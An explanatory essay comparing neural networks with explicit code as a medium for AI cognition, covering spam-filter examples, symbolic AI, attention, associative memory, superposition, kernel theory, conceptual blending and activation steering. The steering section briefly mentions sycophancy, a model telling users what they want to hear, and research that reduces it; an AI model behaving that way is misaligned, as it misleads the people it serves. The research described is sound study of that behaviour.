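# Neural networks or explicit code for AI cognition: what each does well and badly

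## What is the choice between neural networks and explicit code?

A computer can use either a neural network or explicit code as the medium, or substrate, for work that resembles thinking. A neural network is a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs match examples. Explicit code is a program in a language people can read, whose steps and named variables determine what the system does. Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots, do most of their thinking in networks, and their developers can only partly explain how these systems reach an answer. Some researchers therefore want to move much of that thinking into code. Whether this would help depends on which tasks suit each substrate and on whether code that did the same work would still be readable.

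### One small task in both substrates

Consider a filter that decides whether an email is spam. A programmer might write it like this:

```
stranger   = sender not in address_book
money_talk = "prize" in text or "wire transfer" in text
many_links = link_count > 3
spam       = stranger and (money_talk or many_links)
```

A program is a list of exact instructions for a computer, and a variable is a named slot that holds a value. Here `stranger` holds either true or false. Anyone who reads the four lines can work out why a message landed in the junk folder and what a change to the rules would do. The filter also has obvious gaps: it lets through a message that offers a "pr1ze", with a numeral in place of the "i", and a stranger's message with exactly three links. Someone has to notice each gap and edit the code to close it.

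A neural network does the job with nodes, each of which adds up evidence and turns the total into an output. The smallest possible version has one node and three inputs: s, which is 1 if the sender is a stranger and 0 otherwise; m, the number of money phrases; and k, the number of links. The node first computes a total,

z = 1.5s + 2.0m + 0.4k − 3,

and then squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The multipliers 1.5, 2.0 and 0.4 are weights. The score is an activation, a number the network produces internally while it processes one input. Weights stay the same from one email to the next, while activations change.

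The network gives a stranger's message with three links and no money phrases a score of 0.43. Adding a fourth link raises the score to 0.52, while in the program it changes the variable `many_links` from false to true. The network's small change in score for a small change in the email is the simplest form of what this literature calls similarity-based computation, in which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs.

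Training finds the weights, so nobody has to choose them. It usually starts from random numbers and improves them by gradient descent, which measures the error on an example and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. With the standard error measure for yes-or-no questions, each weight w changes to w + η(y − p)x, where y is the correct answer (1 for spam), x is the input that the weight multiplies, and η is a small step size. Suppose a user marks the three-link message as spam and η is 0.1. The weight on links rises from 0.4 to 0.57, the weight on strangers rises from 1.5 to 1.56, and the constant rises from −3 to −2.94. The weight on money phrases doesn't change, because the message had none. The same message now scores 0.58. Training repeats this step over many examples. In *What Even Is This Timeline*, Zack M. Davis (2026) describes the general recipe as picking an architecture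 flexible enough to express any number of programs and then hammering it into the shape of the data.

The one-node filter is still readable because each of its weights applies to a named input. A more realistic filter might take one input for each of 10,000 words and pass them through an intermediate layer of 100 nodes. That layer alone has a million weights, and nobody has stated what any of its nodes stands for, so these weights and nodes are called unlabelled parameters. But the larger network can learn to recognize "pr1ze" by itself once users have marked a few messages containing it.

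Interpretability is research into what the numbers inside a network do. This is hard even though, as *The Story So Far* points out, whoever runs a network can see every node, connection and activation. A modern AI has millions of nodes and trillions of connections. Researchers first looked for a one-to-one match between nodes and concepts, such as a node that responded only to cats, but soon learned that no such match existed.

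### Three separate distinctions

The two filters differ in three separate ways. The network computes by similarity, came from training, and is opaque, while the program computes exactly, was written by a programmer, and is readable. Other systems can combine these properties differently.

Learning can produce readable rules. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to treat outside hospital. The team tried several kinds of neural network and decision trees, branching sets of if-then questions that software derives from data. The networks were right more often than any other method. But when doctors read the trees, they found a rule that would have sent home patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals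 had routinely put these patients into intensive care and so they had recovered well. A network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. The trees belong to a wider family of methods called program synthesis, which automatically write a program that meets a specification or fits examples.

A network also doesn't have to be learned or opaque. Suppose each node outputs 1 when its weighted total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. An "either" node has weights of 1 on `money_talk` and `many_links`, and a threshold of 0.5. A "both" node has weights of 1 on `stranger` and the "either" node's output, and a threshold of 1.5. The two nodes reproduce the last line of the spam program exactly, and anyone can check them with pencil and paper.

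Hand-written code can be unreadable in practice. Many large organisations depend on old programs that several generations of staff have patched, and no current employee can predict what a change will break. Compiled software, the form in which a computer runs a program, is even harder to read. *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out that it looks like a wall of meaningless numbers, as a trained network does, yet nobody concludes from this that people cannot write ordinary software. The essay treats learning as a kind of compiler whose source is data. It accepts that no one can write a large network's weights by hand, but argues that people have wrongly inferred from this that no one can understand them. It also acknowledges a limit to the comparison: a compiled program began as text that a person wrote, but a network did not, so nothing guarantees that a tidy program can be recovered from it.

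Explicit code can also rely on approximate matches. For example, a programmer could write ten lines that compare each new email with old, labeled ones, count the shared words, and copy the label of the closest match.

| System | How it computes | Where it came from | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-line spam program | Exact steps | Written | Yes |
| Large trained spam network | Similarity | Learned | Barely |
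| Pneumonia decision tree | Exact steps | Learned | Yes |
| Two-node network with hand-set weights | Exact steps | Written | Yes |
| Old, much-patched business program | Exact steps | Written | Barely |
| Closest-match spam program | Similarity | Written | Yes |

These distinctions matter because people often present an objection to one property as an objection to networks as a whole. For example, someone who worries that nobody can read a medical model is objecting to opacity. A learned decision tree would meet that objection, though in the pneumonia project using one meant accepting more mistakes.

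### From symbolic AI to trained networks

From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in explicit code. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes their approach, symbolic AI, as relying on formal rules and an encoding of the logical relationships between concepts. An early program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The approach's main commercial success was expert systems, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections using about 450 rules, performed as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. XCON, which configured computer orders, cut a job that could take 90 days to about 90 minutes.

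However, these systems were brittle. They failed on cases just outside their specialty, and large collections of rules were hard to build and maintain. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, was the most determined attempt to fix the brittleness while still using explicit code. Lenat reasoned that programs failed because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people never state, and Cyc's staff set out to enter that knowledge by hand, one concept at a time. The work went on for decades and clearly showed the method's limitation, which is that such a system has only the knowledge that someone has put into words, plus whatever follows from it by logic.

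Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt built a simple learning network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, and in the 1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight in a many-layered network should change. But most of the field considered networks a dead end until about 2012, when researchers trained much larger ones on graphics processors and large collections of data. Networks then overtook hand-written methods in image recognition, speech and translation. Symbolic methods remained in use in areas such as computer algebra and proof checking.

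According to an article in Communications of the ACM, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, warned on several occasions that empirical methods such as neural networks might well yield "some kind of an AI" that even its designers would not understand. The article's own description of today's networks as "utterly unexplainable" is too strong. *Reading Made-Up Minds* recounts that researchers have found internal features that they can turn up or down with predictable effects on behaviour, and have traced some individual computations step by step.

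The argument has continued despite the success of neural networks. Scientific American reports that in 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary. The survey is weaker evidence than direct comparisons on particular tasks, because it measures opinion and AI researchers have often misjudged their field's prospects.

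### Minsky's argument that neither suffices

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, compared the two approaches in terms that people still use. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he called the question of which approach is best "simply a wrong question", because each can handle problems that the other can't.

On this account, the trouble with rules is that they apply only to cases that meet their conditions exactly. Programmers respond by adding more rules, which works well at first, but each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. One remedy is to apply whichever rule fits most closely, but Minsky observed that the rule system then needs a measure of similarity after all.

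Networks did well where many weak pieces of evidence have to be combined, as in recognising patterns or retrieving relevant knowledge. They did badly at parsing sentences, reasoning towards a goal and analysing causes. Minsky traced much of this to a lack of short-term memory. A system has to store half-finished results when it parses a nested sentence, or when it explores one option and then returns to try another. A uniform network that uses the same nodes for every step will overwrite those results. A trained network also has only one fixed measure of similarity, whereas similarity depends on purpose. Two armchairs of identical shape, one much heavier than the other, are alike for someone who wants to sit down but very different for someone who has to carry them.

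Minsky considered opacity the most serious limitation of neural networks. Other parts of a larger system cannot use or reason about the knowledge in a network's weights. Minsky also found this fault in symbolic systems. When a program rewrites a structured logical formula into a standard form, the result can be a long expression whose individual terms mean nothing. Both kinds of system can lose intermediate-level concepts, the parts that are large enough to mean something and small enough to use in an explanation. Minsky proposed building systems out of many components, some symbolic and some networks, with further components to manage them.

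Minsky expected uniform networks to stall beyond a certain size, though he allowed that this size might be very large. Today's language models are enormous and fairly uniform, yet they routinely handle nested sentences and multi-step problems. They can also refer back to long stretches of earlier text, including their own working, which gives them a form of the short-term memory that the networks of 1990 lacked. Their success is therefore stronger evidence against his prediction than against his account of what the earlier networks lacked.

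### The two claims at issue

The present case for explicit code rests on two claims. The first is that similarity-based computation suits some tasks and hinders many others. The standard example of a task it suits is blending concepts. A neural network can mix the numbers that represent "horse" and "bird" to get something in between, while a program that defines each separately has no intermediate concept unless someone writes one. Similarity-based computation is a poor fit for long division or keeping track of who did what to whom, because a close answer is still wrong.

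The second claim is that people should therefore write AI cognition as inspectable code. In Davis's ideal, engineers understand the cognitive work that each part of the brain does and can write code that does it "in purer form". Davis also calls this ambition completely intractable at present, so it is more a standard for judging current practice than a plan. 1a3orn's essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* reports a more practical version, common among people who worry about AI risk. On this view, modern systems are hard to understand and control because they are made of huge blocks of trained numbers, and developers should build from other components.

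The second claim does not follow from the first. Even if networks are poor at arithmetic, code could still be hopeless at recognising cats. Networks could also do every task well, and people could still have good reason to prefer code because they can check it. Experiments on particular tasks can support or undermine the claim about similarity, but the claim about code also requires that someone, or some program, can write the code and that people can still read it once it covers everything the network did.

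## How does a neural network compute by similarity?

A neural network's basic operation compares two lists of numbers. The total in the one-node spam filter is high when the email's numbers are large where the weights are large, so it measures how well the email matches the weights. Larger networks use the same operation to compare words with one another and a clue with a stored memory.

### Dot products and cosines

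A network that handles language first turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for it. Training places the embeddings so that related words lie close together. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose that horse = (4, 3), donkey = (3, 4) and truck = (3, −4). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

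horse · donkey = 4×3 + 3×4 = 24

horse · truck = 4×3 + 3×(−4) = 0

The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. All three vectors here have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 for horse and donkey and 0 for horse and truck. If donkey were (6, 8), its dot product with horse would double to 48, but the cosine would stay at 0.96.

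Both measures change gradually, as the spam filter's score did. For example, moving donkey from (3, 4) to (3.1, 4) raises the dot product only from 24 to 24.4.

### Attention as a soft lookup

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use dot products to bring in information from other words, a mechanism called attention. In the sentence "The horse kicked the gate because it was frightened," the network needs information about the horse when it processes the word "it". The network multiplies each word's current vector by three learned matrices, or grids of numbers, to get three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information the word needs, the key labels the information the word can provide, and the value holds the information that is passed on.

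The network takes the dot product of the query for "it" with the key of each word, which gives each word a score. (Transformers also divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key.) A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of word i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over all words)

Finally, the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If "horse" scores 2, "gate" scores 1 and "kicked" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11.

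| Word | Score | Weight | Weight if all scores are five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| gate | 1 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| kicked | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 60, the original weights would give 16.9, a blend that matches none of them. The larger scores would give 10.07, which is close to 10, the value for "horse". Training can produce larger scores by making the queries or keys longer, so a system built on similarity can come very close to an exact lookup.

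How close it comes depends on how many other items there are and how high they score. If the top two scores were 10 and 9.5, the higher one would get only 62% of the weight between them. A word that scored 10 against 10,000 words that each scored 0 would get 69%, because many tiny weights add up. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) proved a bound on the retrieval error. The bound grows with the number of stored items and shrinks exponentially as the gap between the right item and its nearest rival widens.

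Some earlier memory systems picked the single best match. Ramsauer and colleagues write that later designs replaced this hard choice with softmax to make the lookup differentiable. Gradient descent relies on calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and a hard choice usually stays the same until it jumps to a different item.

### Recovering a whole memory from a part

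Attention closely resembles the Hopfield network, an associative memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) defines an associative memory as a store that finds items by their content and can correct errors in the request. The paper gives the example of a picture of a strawberry, which reminds people of the fruit's smell and taste even if the picture is distorted.

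A network of eight nodes can show how this works. Suppose it has to store two patterns:

A = (+1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1)

Every pair of nodes has a weight. The weight goes up by 1 for each stored pattern in which the two nodes have the same sign, and down by 1 for each in which their signs differ. No pattern is stored in a location of its own, because every weight reflects all of them. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a clue, and each node takes the sign of the weighted total of the other nodes' values.

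If the network receives only the first half of A as a clue, with zeros for the rest, the clue's dot product is 4 with A and 0 with B. The eight weighted totals are then 4 times A plus 0 times B, so every node takes the value it has in A, including the four whose values were missing. The network can also correct mistakes. If the clue is a full copy of A with the first value flipped, the dot products are 6 with A and −2 with B, and A still determines the sign at every node.

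Ordinary computer memory stores each value at a numbered address, and a program fetches the value by giving that number. Addresses 1,000 and 1,001 can hold unrelated values, so a nearly correct address is no better than a random one. But the correct address returns exactly what the program stored there, no matter how many similar items the memory holds. An associative memory can work from an incomplete or damaged request, but it may return the wrong item, or a mixture of several similar ones.

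Hopfield's design also has limited capacity. With D nodes it can reliably store about 0.14D random patterns, or 140 patterns for 1,000 nodes. Krotov and colleagues explain this limit by comparing signal with noise. The stored pattern that matches the clue contributes a signal of about D, while the K patterns in the memory also produce random noise with a typical size of √(K×D). For 1,000 nodes and 140 patterns, the signal is 1,000 and the noise is about 370, and adding more patterns makes errors common. Giving the best match disproportionately more weight raises the capacity. Squaring each comparison before adding them up makes capacity grow with D², and using an exponential instead makes it grow as 2^(D/2).

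Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version from patterns of +1 and −1 to patterns of arbitrary numbers. Their network compares the clue with every stored pattern, applies softmax to the results and returns the weighted average of the patterns. It typically finds the right pattern in one step, whereas older Hopfield networks may need several. The calculation exactly matches only a simplified form of attention. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that it gives a single attention unit, or head, without the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values in a real transformer.

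The comparison still helps describe what real heads do. The formula can return one pattern, an average of a few similar ones or an average of all of them, depending on how well separated the patterns are. In the transformers that Ramsauer and colleagues examined, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers tended to average over a subset. So attention can act as a nearly exact lookup, but in these networks it often pooled information instead.

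Attention searches the text that the network is currently processing as its memory. A network stores what it learned in training in its weights, and recent work treats these as an associative memory too. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, describes research in which transformers store associations in their weight matrices as outer products. The outer product of a key k and a value v is a grid of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. A matrix can hold many associations as the sum of their grids. Multiplying that matrix by one key k returns the matching value, scaled by k · k, plus a contribution from every other stored value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with k.

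*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) calculates exactly how many associations a matrix of this kind can hold if the right answer only has to score higher than all the others. For embeddings with d entries, the limit n satisfies d² = 2n log n. With 4,096 entries, a matrix could hold about 630,000 associations, compared with 4,096 if every key had to be at right angles to the rest.

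### Storing more features than dimensions

In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent many more words and concepts than that. It stores the extra features, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", along directions that overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

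*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features in two dimensions. The three directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each layer's totals, replacing negative numbers with zero. Here that gives 1, 0 and 0, which are the features' actual strengths. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and leave (0, 0), the same result as when none are active, so the two cases can't be distinguished in any later step. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

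High-dimensional spaces have room for many more directions that barely overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the typical overlap between random directions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 1/64, or 0.016. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1. Their overlaps with any other feature are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and the total noise is typically √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the noise would be about 1.6, larger than the signal of 1.

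Even noise of 0.16 against a signal of 1 can cause errors when a network stores many features. Suppose that it stores 100,000, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5. About 70 absent features would then be counted as present, alongside the 100 active ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the false alarms to fewer than one on average, but the network would miss about three of the active features. A network can set such a threshold by subtracting a constant before it applies ReLU. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes ReLU as essential because it suppresses small amounts of interference.

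Trained networks use superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks learned to use it during training and arranged their features into triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, though it was unclear how much of this would carry over to large networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for it in four families of openly available language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the overlaps between the vectors each model uses to choose its next word. Doubling the number of dimensions roughly halved the average squared overlap, as the geometry predicts. The study treated each word or word piece as one feature, and abstract concepts, which are harder to count, may behave differently.

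Random directions are also a poor model of related features. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models align related features to share information between them, instead of keeping all features as separate as possible. An overlap between "horse" and "donkey" lets what a network learns about one carry over to the other. It also makes the two easier to confuse, and this error doesn't average out as random noise does.

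### Is "similarity-based" the right label?

A theorem by Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers the most general argument for calling networks similarity-based. A kernel machine is an older learning method that keeps its training examples and compares each new case with them. Its output has the form

y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b,

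where x is the new case, x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, and K, the kernel, measures how similar two cases are. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on set how much each example counts, and b is a constant.

The spam filter shows why training leads to something like this. In the earlier example, a user marked a stranger's message with three links as spam, and one training step raised that message's total by 0.63. The same step changes every other email's total by 0.057 times the dot product of the two emails' inputs (counting the constant as an input that is always 1). A stranger's message with one link has a dot product of 5 with the marked one, so its total rises by 0.29. A message from a known sender with no links has a dot product of 1, so its total rises by 0.06. Each training example therefore changes a new email's total in proportion to the similarity between the two, and the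 finished filter's total for that email is its starting total plus the sum of these changes.

For a network with many layers, Domingos compares cases by their gradients instead of their inputs. A gradient lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Two cases are similar if changing the same weights would affect both outputs in the same way. Domingos adds up this similarity over the course of training and calls the total the path kernel.

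The result has several limits. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, and Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that the steps used in practice are large enough to cause significant errors. They derived an exact version for ordinary steps, but in general it is a sum of many kernel machines, one for each step. The coefficients in Domingos's formula also depend on the new case, unlike those of a standard kernel machine. Domingos acknowledges this, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, consider it difficult to interpret. In their tests, the kernel helped to explain how networks solved simple problems. On the harder task of working out which parts of a flat shape were connected, the networks failed on cases too unlike their training examples, as the theorem would suggest.

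A more basic problem is that the theorem allows almost any measure of similarity. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but close together according to the path kernel. A network that had learned a precise rule could also fit the formula, with a kernel that counted two cases as similar when the rule treated them alike. The theorem therefore describes how training examples shape a network but does not show that the network can only make rough comparisons. Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) similarly separates learning from architecture. It argues that the success of deep learning supports the old idea that learning is a gradual adjustment of associations, but that this success also depends on designs far beyond anything the early associationists had in mind.

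Later work gives good reason to think that networks discover new ways to represent their data, though Domingos took the theorem to cast doubt on this common view. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that, in the theory of deep learning, a network learns features when its kernel changes during training. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives kernels that adapt to the training data in this way. On standard test datasets, these kernels made smaller errors than kernels that stayed fixed.

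A transformer can use several measures of similarity at once, which weakens Minsky's complaint that a trained network has only one. The two armchairs described earlier have the same shape but different weights. If the first number in each vector stands for shape and the second for weight, the heavy chair is (1, 1), the light one is (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. An attention head whose matrices keep only the first number would give them a cosine of 1, while a head that keeps only the second would give them a cosine of −1. The first measure suits someone who wants to sit down, and the second suits someone who has to carry the chairs.

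Layers with a function such as ReLU between them can also change which cases are close together. The standard test is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Similarity between the raw inputs is misleading here, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) are as far apart as possible but need the same answer. Krotov and colleagues recount that Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron without an intermediate layer cannot compute it. Two intermediate nodes are enough:

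h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give intermediate values of (1, 0) and an output of 1. The input (0, 0) gives intermediate values of (0, 0), and (1, 1) gives (2, 1), but both lead to an output of 0. Like the two-node spam network with hand-set weights, this network follows an exact logical rule. Researchers have also found exact procedures that networks learned through training.

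Similarity can also help to keep a computation exact. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes a turnstile controller that represents each state (locked or unlocked) and each input (a token or a push) as a long random vector. A binding operation combines the vectors in each rule, such as "locked plus token gives unlocked", into a single vector, and the controller is the sum of the four rule vectors. Combining this sum with the current state and input produces the vector for the next state plus some noise. The system then compares the noisy vector with the known state vectors and replaces it with the most similar one. Each step starts from a clean vector, so small errors don't build up as they would in a chain of approximate calculations. If the vectors are too short for the number of rules, however,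 the noise can make the wrong state the closest match.

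## Why does similarity suit blending concepts, perception and analogy?

A state halfway between locked and unlocked would be useless in a turnstile, but many kinds of thinking depend on in-between cases. Someone who imagines a winged horse or recognises a badly drawn cat has to go beyond the examples they have seen, and similarity to those examples is a good guide.

Conceptual blending builds a new idea from parts of two others. Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, illustrate it with a magazine report on a catamaran that was trying to beat a clipper's record from San Francisco to Boston. The clipper had sailed in 1853 and the catamaran was sailing in 1993, but the magazine gave the catamaran a 4.5-day lead over the clipper's "ghost". The two voyages are the inputs. What they share, a boat sailing from San Francisco to Boston, forms a "generic space" that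 connects them. The blend takes only part of each input, keeping both boats and their positions but dropping the 140 years between them. It also adds a race between the boats, which is in neither input. Fauconnier and Turner call this emergent structure.

### Why blending is cheap with vectors

A network can mix two concepts with one formula:

blend = (1 − t) × first vector + t × second vector

Setting t to 0.5 gives the average, and other values between 0 and 1 give more weight to one concept. The average of horse (4, 3) and donkey (3, 4) is (3.5, 3.5), which has a cosine of 0.99 with each and would be a sensible place for "mule". The average of two unrelated concepts is also recognisably similar to both. Horse and truck (3, −4) have a cosine of 0 with each other, but their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each. This similarity falls slowly as more concepts are added. For n unrelated vectors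 of equal length, the average has a cosine of 1/√n with each, or 0.5 for four concepts.

The later layers of a network can process a blend of two concepts because they multiply and add whatever numbers they receive. In ordinary code, someone would have to write each blend by hand, and 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs. A program could average the concepts' vectors in a few lines, but it would first need good vectors, which come from training.

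Programs blended pictures before neural networks made it easy. *A Pig, an Angel and a Cactus Walk Into a Blender* (2017) traces the work back to the Boat-House experiment of 2002 and describes a system called Divago that made new creatures from existing ones. By 2015, researchers were turning one visual concept into another by doing arithmetic on vectors inside image networks.

An average of two concepts may not be a real blend. The test in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) requires a blend to have at least one property that both inputs shape together and at least one that neither input has. For example, a paddock for winged horses would need a roof. Averaging "horse" and "bird" can supply the wings, but working out that the paddock needs a roof takes further steps.

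### Word arithmetic and its flaws

Vectors can also represent the relation between two concepts, as the difference between them. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) puts four words at the corners of a square, with royalty as the first number and gender as the second: man = (−1, −1), woman = (−1, 1), king = (1, −1) and queen = (1, 1). Then

king − man + woman = (1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1) = queen.

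The four words form a parallelogram, so psychologists call this the parallelogram model of analogy. The model dates from 1973 and became famous when embeddings learned from large collections of text appeared to follow it.

Real embeddings follow it less neatly. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard software doesn't allow any of the three input words as an answer. The usual method got 74% of a standard test set right with that ban but only 21% without it, mostly because it returned an input word, such as completing "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". The step from "man" to "woman" is often so short that the result is still closest to "king", and the ban then forces the software to choose another nearby word. The ban also distorted research on prejudice in embeddings. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", the software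 answered "nurse", but it answered "doctor" once that word was allowed.

A newer study suggests that the parallelogram describes good analogies better than it describes how anyone produces them. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 word analogies to six language models and compared their answers with ones people had given earlier. On average, human raters preferred the answers from five of the six models to those from people. The models' advantage was larger where their answers fitted the parallelogram better, as measured in a separate set of word embeddings. Similarity to the third word alone did not explain this pattern. The advantage disappeared when the study compared only the most common answers, so much of it came from people's occasional poor answers.

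Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms inside four of the models. The models' own vectors were much worse at predicting the human ratings than the separate embeddings were. A language model can therefore produce an analogy that fits the parallelogram pattern without computing it by adding and subtracting word vectors.

### Steering a model by adding a direction

Better evidence that vector addition has real effects inside language models comes from activation steering. Researchers add a vector v to the model's activations h while it writes:

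h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes in the opposite direction. In 2024 Anthropic, an AI company, demonstrated a related method with Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers amplified one internal feature, which made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation.

Later work on "persona vectors" automated the search for directions that represent character traits. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used this method for ten personality traits. They prompted a model to answer questions first with a trait and then without it, averaged the activations for each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other. A second model then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait:

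| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The first trait can be adjusted by degrees. The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability, and it was hard to make self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its safety training. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised both traits, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" made the model sociable but less kind. On a separate personality test, steering scored 9.60, almost the same as the 9.61 for models trained on examples of each personality.

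Other work has found directions that are useful for tasks they weren't extracted for. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors taken from a model's role-playing reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, about as well as a vector built for that purpose. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a single direction in several openly available models that is associated with helpful, professional behaviour.

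Combining directions is less reliable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one model, with both vectors at full strength. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and in 40 both dropped by more than 20 points from the level each had reached alone. This is a severe test, because adding two vectors at full strength can disrupt a model more than averaging them would.

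The angles between directions explain part of the problem. If two vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, their sum pushes by 1 + c along each. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for "concise" and "expert" writing, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding the first pair would give 0.55 times the intended push along each direction, and the second pair 1.46 times. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a similar problem when researchers add personality vectors to a model's weights instead of its activations. The correlation between intended and measured strength was about 0.9 for a single trait but about 0.58 when all five traits were merged.

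One remedy is to remove the second vector's component along the first. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares this with averaging the two vectors and with applying them at different layers. All three methods have to manage the overlap that makes related concepts easy to blend.

### Houseboats, boathouses and pet fish

Addition gives the same result in either order, so boat + house equals house + boat. But a houseboat is a boat that people live in, and a boathouse is a building that houses boats. Both combine the same two concepts but structure them differently, and that difference is lost in a sum or an average.

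Explicit code can. Goguen, in *Formal Notation for Conceptual Blending*, wrote out both concepts in a specification language. In simplified form:

```
house:      lives_in(resident, house)              on(house, land)
boat:       rides(passenger, boat)                 on(boat, water)
houseboat:  lives_and_rides(resident, houseboat)   on(houseboat, water)
boathouse:  lives_in(boat, boathouse)              on(boathouse, land)
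```

In the blend "boathouse", the boat takes the place of the house's resident. The language Goguen used treats boats and people as different types, so he had to add an explicit conversion from one to the other. He took the need for this conversion as a sign of metaphor. Matching the same parts in other ways gives a boat that carries houses and an amphibious vehicle that people can live in. Fox Harrell's program, which listed every possible blend, also found a boat to live in that transports other boats to live in.

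This precision takes work, because Goguen had to choose the types and relations and decide which part of a house corresponds to which part of a boat. The names in the code are also arbitrary, so nothing in it connects `water` with getting wet. Eppe, Maclean and colleagues (2018), in *A computational framework for conceptual blending*, automated the search for what two inputs have in common, though people still have to write the input concepts. Before merging the inputs, their program has to generalise one of the conflicting statements, or an object would be on land and on water at once. This still leaves a huge number of blends, most of them useless, so the program scores each one by criteria adapted from Fauconnier and Turner.

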